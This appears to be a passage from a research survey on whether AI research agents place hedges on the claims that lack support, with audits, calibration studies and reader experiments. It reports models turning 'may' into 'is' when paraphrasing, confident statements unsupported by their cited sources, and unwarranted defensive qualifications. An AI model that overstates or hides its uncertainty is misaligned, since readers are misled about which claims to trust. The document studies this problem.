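Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, audited public search and research systems in August 2025. They used 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in various fields. The audit has four main steps:

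1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and marks those that help answer the question.
2. A program downloads the pages that the answer lists as sources.
3. A language model judges, for each sentence and each page, whether the page supports the sentence.
4. A language model rates the confidence of the answer's language from 1 to 5.

A relevant statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed pages supports it. An answer counts as overconfident if it gives only one side of a debate and has a confidence score of 5. The last column below is calculated from the published rates of one-sided and overconfident answers.

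| System | Relevant statements without support | Overconfident answers to debate questions | One-sided answers with the top confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 31% | 19% | 38% |
| Bing search | 23% | 30% | 61% |
| Perplexity search | 32% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 47% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5 search | 59% | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 13% | 15% | 28% |
| You.com Deep Research | 75% | 20% | 31% |
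| You.com ARI | 63% | not given | not given |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 98% | 6% | 9% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54% | 11% | 14% |

The paper's method gives one confidence score to each answer, although the abstract mentions "statement-level analysis (decomposition, confidence scoring)", which suggests a score for each statement. The scoring prompt describes the five levels in terms of "this sentence", but it includes the whole answer and calls for a single label.

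The audit therefore can't show which statements a report hedges. GPT-5 Deep Research reports averaged 142 statements. About 124 were relevant, and about 15 of those had no support in any listed source. A report that hedged exactly those 15 could get the same confidence score as one that hedged 15 well-supported statements.

Systems with more unsupported statements tend to sound less confident, but this doesn't show that they hedge the specific statements that lack support. Across the ten systems with both figures, the rank correlation between unsupported statements and top confidence scores is −0.64. Perplexity's research mode, for example, had far more unsupported statements than its search mode and sounded far less certain. The less reliable systems could produce this pattern by using a cautious tone throughout or by opening every report with a general caveat. The two figures also come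 from different sets of questions, because the overconfidence rates cover only the debates.

The rates of unsupported statements are rough. The model's judgements of support correlated at 0.62 with human judgements. About 15% of web addresses returned an error, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. For GPT-5 Deep Research and You.com ARI, the printed shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, even though they are shares of different totals, so the table may contain a mistake.

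To fix the audit, researchers would have to score confidence for each statement and remove each hedge before checking the claim against its source, because a page describing one small trial might support "the coating may reduce corrosion" but not "the coating reduces corrosion".

Other report audits have the same gap. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also checks claims that have no citation of their own, by tracing them to citations in earlier sentences. But its source check excludes claims with no identifiable support, which are the ones that most need a hedge. *RubricAtlas* (2026) has one rule on whether the evidence supports a conclusion's certainty and another on how a report treats conflicts and uncertainties. It applies both rules to the report as a whole.

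### How hard it is to label the claims

A claim can match its cited page and still be wrong, because the page may be outdated, disputed or unrepresentative. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore compared claims in research reports with the wider scientific literature. They recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed questions in areas where they had published and then checked claims from the resulting reports.

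A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. In four out of five of these, the researchers had planted an error in a real sentence, such as a misattributed citation, a reversal of cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. They missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors, depending on how well they did on the sound claims.

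The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent challenged existing labels with evidence, and the specialists decided whether the agent's case was stronger. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable when auditing labels than when labelling unaided, though some of the gain may reflect better agents.

Errors in labeling claims as doubtful or sound could hide good hedge placement. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are doubtful, and that a system hedges 120 of the doubtful claims and 80 of the sound ones. The true lift is 3.0, because 60% of the hedged claims are doubtful, compared with 20% of all claims. If the labels were right only 61% of the time for both kinds of claim, the measured lift would be about 1.2, and the hedges would look almost randomly placed. If the labels were right 91% of the time, it would be about 2.3.

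DeepFact also labels whole sentences, so if one part is wrong or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. This avoids errors in splitting sentences into claims, but the labels can't show whether a hedge applies to that part or to another.

### An agent that scores its own claims

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a research agent that writes a confidence score beside the claims in its report. The module that researches each section alternates between thinking, searching and reading, and updates its confidence as it goes. When it researched the Chinese investor Duan Yongping, its confidence was 3 after the first search, rose to 8 after it read a page listing his principles, and fell to 5 after another search.

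Yuan and colleagues say that the score reflects how well the evidence supports the current conclusion, not the chance that the final answer is right. That would be a good basis for hedging a report, but they did not test it as one. They ran three tests:

- On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the research module got 62% right.
- On xBench-DeepSearch, a set of search questions, its calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o.
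- On DeepResearch Bench, which rates the quality of reports, the full agent scored 34, compared with 49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research.

The first two tests cover answers to single questions, and the third does not check the confidence scores. None of them shows whether a claim scored 3 has weaker support than a claim scored 8 in the same report.

The only evidence on this is one example report, about the investment philosophies of Duan, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. The three main sections printed in the paper contain 20 scores. They range from 6 to 8 in Duan's section, from 3 to 5 in Buffett's, and from 3 to 4 in Munger's. The scores therefore mostly distinguish one section from another, and are much less useful for identifying weak claims within a section.

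Yuan and colleagues write that the agent "consistently" gives higher confidence to claims with objective evidence, such as quantitative data. But in the section on Duan, the two claims with figures score 6 and the general descriptions of his approach score 8. Yuan and colleagues define high confidence as a score above 6, and give Buffett's preference for companies with lasting competitive advantages as an example. In the report, that claim scores 5, and the Coca-Cola investment that illustrates it scores 3.

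The wording doesn't vary with the scores either. The report puts a score of 3 next to the unhedged claim that one purchase "demonstrates" Buffett's recognition of Apple's strengths. If someone copied the text without the scores, no sign of doubt would remain.

*DualStake* (2026), which also tracks an agent's confidence during its search, notes that calibration for research agents has received relatively little attention.

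### Doubts that disappear between the source and the report

An agent can drop a hedge just by paraphrasing a source. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3-8B stated that the disease was the explanation.

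The expressed certainty changed in 38% to 64% of cases when the models paraphrased scientific findings, and in 44% to 75% when they rewrote the findings as news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. A language model rated these changes, and its ratings agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did.

Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Research agents may be especially prone to this because they often summarise pages into notes, turn the notes into sections and then summarise the sections. However, Belem and colleagues tested single sentences, not complete reports.

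A system can record its uncertainty and still leave it out of the answer. In Pham Van and Tran's system, each note from the model's memory has a well-calibrated confidence level. When Qwen wrote the answers, claims from memory were right 80% of the time if they were marked with "I am confident" or "certainly", and 28% of the time if they were marked with "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of the answers had no such wording, and their claims from memory were right only 59% of the time.

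Models may also encode the strength of evidence without expressing it in their answers. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain information about the strength of evidence for a medical claim that is missing from the grades the models state. However, the evidence grades in its dataset are closely tied to each claim's origin and writing style, so the activations may partly reflect those instead.

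### Hedges that the evidence does not call for

Models also add hedges that their material doesn't justify. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing hedges against sources. The researchers had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers and counted qualifications with no basis in the original paragraph. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6-Astra added many. Its versions of paragraphs analysing results had 1.3 such qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none.

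The amount of hedging depended on the request. None of the models added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish the paragraph, but even those that otherwise added few did so when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The paragraph and its evidence were the same in both cases.

Two PhD students then compared 60 of the added qualifications with the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. GPT-6-Astra was better at choosing which claims to withdraw. Of the 18 changes that both students classed as retractions, eight concerned overstated or contradicted claims, eight concerned interpretations of results, and none withdrew a claim that both students considered supported.

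These figures don't measure hedge precision or coverage. The sample of 60 qualifications included only those without a basis in the paragraph, so it left out the best-grounded hedges. Most of the claims were checked because the model had apparently retracted them, so the results don't show how many overstated claims it left unchanged.

Reviews of existing research show a similar mismatch. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems whether anyone had already studied 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Most of the others were labeled "hedged", which includes calling a question partly studied.

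On a second set of open questions, Zyskind replaced the most closely related paper with one that shared only the topic. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, although the systems classified over 90% of the questions as open in both cases. So the hedging depended more on whether a similar paper was available than on whether the systems classified a question as open.

The answers overstated what the cited papers had done. On questions from the newly accepted papers, the answers contained 43 claims that a cited paper nearly or fully answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34.

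In a larger test, such checks rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. As a yes-or-no signal, the checks had an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with roughly 0.7 for the best confidence scores on biographies. The right and wrong claims came from different kinds of question, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Still, models may be much better at recognizing doubtful claims when they can reread the source than when they rely on memory, even if their first drafts don't hedge those claims.

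### What a direct test would need

*DeepTRACE* provides support checks without the position of the hedges, and Liao and colleagues provide hedges without a full set of labelled claims. *RIGOURATE* (2026) offers a possible model for combining the two, because it compares how far claims in scientific papers overstate their evidence with how certain they sound. The same comparison for research agents would need:

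- complete reports from several agents, with saved copies of every page they read, including the pages they didn't cite
- a list of the claims in each report, with each hedge recorded separately and matched to its claim
- a label for each claim without its hedge, showing whether the sources state it firmly, state it with reservations, disagree about it, contradict it or don't mention it
- a second label for whether the wider literature supports the claim, so that errors copied from a source can be counted separately
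- the agent's own verdict after rereading the source, which would show whether it missed the doubt or left it out of the text

Twenty reports might be enough to detect a fairly strong effect. At the rates for GPT-5 Deep Research, they would contain about 2,480 relevant statements, 310 of them unsupported. If the agent hedged 5% of the statements (124) at random, about 16 of the hedges would fall on unsupported ones. With a lift of 2, 31 would. Chance alone would very rarely produce that difference, but the sample would need to be larger if hedges cluster in a few reports.

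Specialists could estimate precision and coverage without checking every claim. They could label all 124 hedged claims and a random sample of, say, 300 unhedged ones, then weight the results. Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim can take hours. At two hours each, the 424 claims would take about 850 hours, not counting any second round to correct the labels.

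## Does it matter to readers which claim carries the hedge?

The placement of hedges can matter a great deal to readers. In a 2026 experiment on working with an AI partner, hedging only the wrong moves led people to accept far fewer of them, without significantly reducing how many correct moves they accepted. When the model's own uncertainty determined which moves were hedged, people became more doubtful but no better at telling right moves from wrong ones. There is less evidence on long answers, where readers seldom stop to judge every claim.

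### Hedges in a puzzle dialogue

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of a puzzle game. A human player saw a target pattern of four pieces and described each piece to an AI partner, GPT-4.1, which chose from 24 similar-looking pieces. The player could not see the available pieces or the AI's board. The researchers showed the recorded dialogues to 210 people, who took the player's point of view and rated how likely each of a series of moves was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. After rating each move, they chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

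Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves:

| Version | What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Apparent confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The AI's own message, often vague | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Description | The message plus an exact description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Exact hedges | The description, with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 59 |
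| Model-placed hedges | The description, with a hedge wherever the model reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| Visible board | The original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

The AI sounded about equally unsure in the two hedged versions, which differed in which moves were hedged. With exact hedges, acceptance of wrong moves fell significantly, from 59% with the description alone to 34%, while acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant. People who saw exact hedges told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

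The model placed hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, a precision of 69%. Acceptance of those 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the 29 wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%. No change in acceptance from the description alone was statistically significant, but the researchers did not separately test the large drop on the 13 right moves. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 27 percentage points smaller with model-placed hedges than with exact ones, a statistically significant difference.

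About 64% of the moves in the study were wrong, so a precision of 69% gives a lift of only about 1.1. On these moves, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The experiment therefore compared perfectly placed hedges with hedges placed almost at random. It doesn't show how people would respond to hedges of middling quality, such as those of the trained Llama-3-8B, which had a lift of about 1.5.

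The task was also a dialogue rather than a long text. Each message reported one move, so the hedge clearly applied to that move, and the researchers asked participants to judge every move. A reader of a biography has to notice the hedge, work out which claim it covers and decide whether to check that claim.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a general disclaimer with marks on individual words. They gave 400 people two difficult tasks, logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimates of how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a closing reminder to verify it. A third group saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. (A fourth had to work out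 the recommended answer from hints.)

The results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |

Highlighting significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. They also followed right advice less often, but that drop was not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and this may be due to chance because it was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons of that ratio across the two tasks (p = 0.04). Neither warning significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

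The disclaimer did better, but this is weak evidence against marking specific claims, because word probabilities partly reflect phrasing and were probably poor guides to error here. Bo and colleagues also controlled which answer the advice recommended, so there was little reason to expect the argument's errors to fall on its least probable words. Participants could not ask follow-up questions or look anything up.

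Marks on specific numbers worked much better in an earlier experiment where people could check them. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had 120 people use a search tool based on GPT-3 to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. For one of three groups, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For another, it also highlighted the other measurements in green.

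On two routine comparisons, all three groups were highly accurate. On a third, chosen because the tool tended to get a measurement wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks. Most of the improvement came from people searching again. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question on the preceding routine task, and 15 of 31 did so on the error-prone one. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did so on each task.

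The conditions favoured the marks, because the researchers chose an error that came with low confidence and supplied the tool with correct measurements for later queries. An error like the one about Edda Korvin's doctorate, which the model repeats with full confidence, would have had no red mark, and in the third group it would have been marked green. Still, the experiment shows that people will act on a well-placed mark if checking is easy.

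General warnings give readers nothing specific to check, and their effects seem less dependable. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated AI disclaimers almost exactly as influential as financial and medical ones, and still found AI content fairly credible. Some took a disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest or aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it.

A confidence rating for a whole answer can also be misunderstood. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence and source indicators on 5,151 people who read answers about gardening, maths or medicine. The indicators slightly changed how people perceived the answers, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In interviews with eight other users, some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others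 took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. The difference matters for a biography, because one that is 85% accurate could easily contain five errors.

Hedges in a model's own words can also lower reliance. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that such hedges reduced 404 participants' confidence in the system and their agreement with its answers. That result alone doesn't show whether people can use hedges to tell which claims are less certain. Band and colleagues' forecasting tests offer more direct evidence, because readers' confidence became better calibrated when the text gave levels of confidence for different possible answers.

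### Marks and hedges in long answers

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of hedge placement in long text. In the study, 18 regular users of language models received long answers about people, historical events or scientific subjects, and prepared each text for a teammate with only five checks available. In one condition, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. In the other, the system marked specific details or relations between details, ranked them by priority and explained what might be wrong.

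With sentence labels, participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with specific marks. With specific marks, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. One participant said the specific marks showed which part of a sentence needed checking.

The specific marks came with rankings, explanations and suggested ways to check, so placement alone may not explain the improvement. Participants also didn't always recognise the errors they checked. With the specific marks, nearly all of their checks were on real errors, but only 72.5% of their verdicts were right. With sentence labels, 62.5% were right, and the difference was not significant.

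LoGU's reader ratings concern the amount of hedging more than its placement. Yang and colleagues had three computer science graduates rate the helpfulness and fluency of Mistral-7B's answers to 100 requests. The raters compared the original answers, answers written with an instruction to express uncertainty, and answers from models trained with a target of 20% or 60% hedged claims. They found the 20% version most helpful, though slightly less fluent than the original. The 60% version was clearly worse on both measures.

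The percentages are settings for the training texts, not exact shares of hedges in the answers. With the 20% setting, hedges made up about 25% of the claims in biographies, 18% in LongFact answers and 17% in WildHallu answers. The raters said suitable hedges usefully pointed out important information the model lacked, such as a date of birth.

The raters saw each claim already marked as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and were instructed to judge helpfulness by the balance of the three. An ordinary reader doesn't know which claims are wrong. The ratings therefore show that people who can see the errors prefer an answer with fewer errors and a moderate number of hedges, but not that the hedges would help someone find the errors.

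People's impressions of an interaction can also differ from how well they judge its claims. In the puzzle experiment, participants who saw the original messages rated the interaction as smoothest, at 4.1 out of 5, even though they accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Those who saw exact hedges rated it 3.3. In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), 148 people completed tasks with answers that highlighted doubtful content, removed it or made it vaguer. The study mainly examined how each treatment affected trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the remaining claims deserve it.

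No published study seems to have tested readers on long answers that differ only in which claims are hedged, with the text and the number of hedges kept the same. One group could read version C of the Korvin biography, which hedges two errors and one sound claim, while another reads the same text with all three hedges on sound claims.

### Do hedges make unhedged errors more believable?

If only some claims have hedges, readers may assume that someone has checked the others. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty for parts of an answer, raises this concern about highlighting, especially for errors that a model repeats confidently. Research on warning labels calls this the implied truth effect, which *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes as unlabelled content seeming more accurate than it is.

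The puzzle experiment gives mixed evidence. With model-placed hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62%, as the worry would predict, but the rise was not significant. With exact hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%, and the AI also sounded less confident on those moves. Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for that fall. It may have happened because participants compared the hedged moves with their descriptions, found real errors and became more suspicious of the AI in general. Misplaced hedges would give them less reason for suspicion.

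Studies of other labels also have conflicting results. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on AI-generated images were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. According to the paper, an earlier study of labels on headlines found no such effect. The image labels showed where an image came from, not whether a claim was doubtful, so they are only roughly comparable to hedges.

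Some people say they are less careful with text that is unmarked or presented with high confidence. One of the 18 participants in the study by Mei and colleagues admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. An interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Readers can reasonably place some extra trust in unhedged claims if the hedges are well placed. In the Korvin biography, 30% of all claims are wrong, compared with only one of the seven unhedged claims in version C (14%). Readers have had much less reason to place extra trust in unhedged answers from real models. In Sadi and colleagues' test, 40% of unhedged answers were wrong, compared with 44% of all answers.

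Marking every phrase avoids leaving some text unexplained. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tested designs for showing factuality scores with 208 people, who preferred and trusted an answer with every phrase colour-coded and found it easier to check than plain text. In an earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), such marks raised trust overall but lowered it among people who had initially thought the answer accurate.

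Full marking can also falsely reassure readers, because it would mark a confident error as reliable. *HoT* (2025), which highlights the facts that support an answer, warns that highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. In the car experiment, adding green marks to the red ones made little difference to accuracy (58% against 53%), and the groups were too small to show which design was better. *SpanUQ* recommends telling readers that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness. A general caveat could do this alongside the specific hedges.
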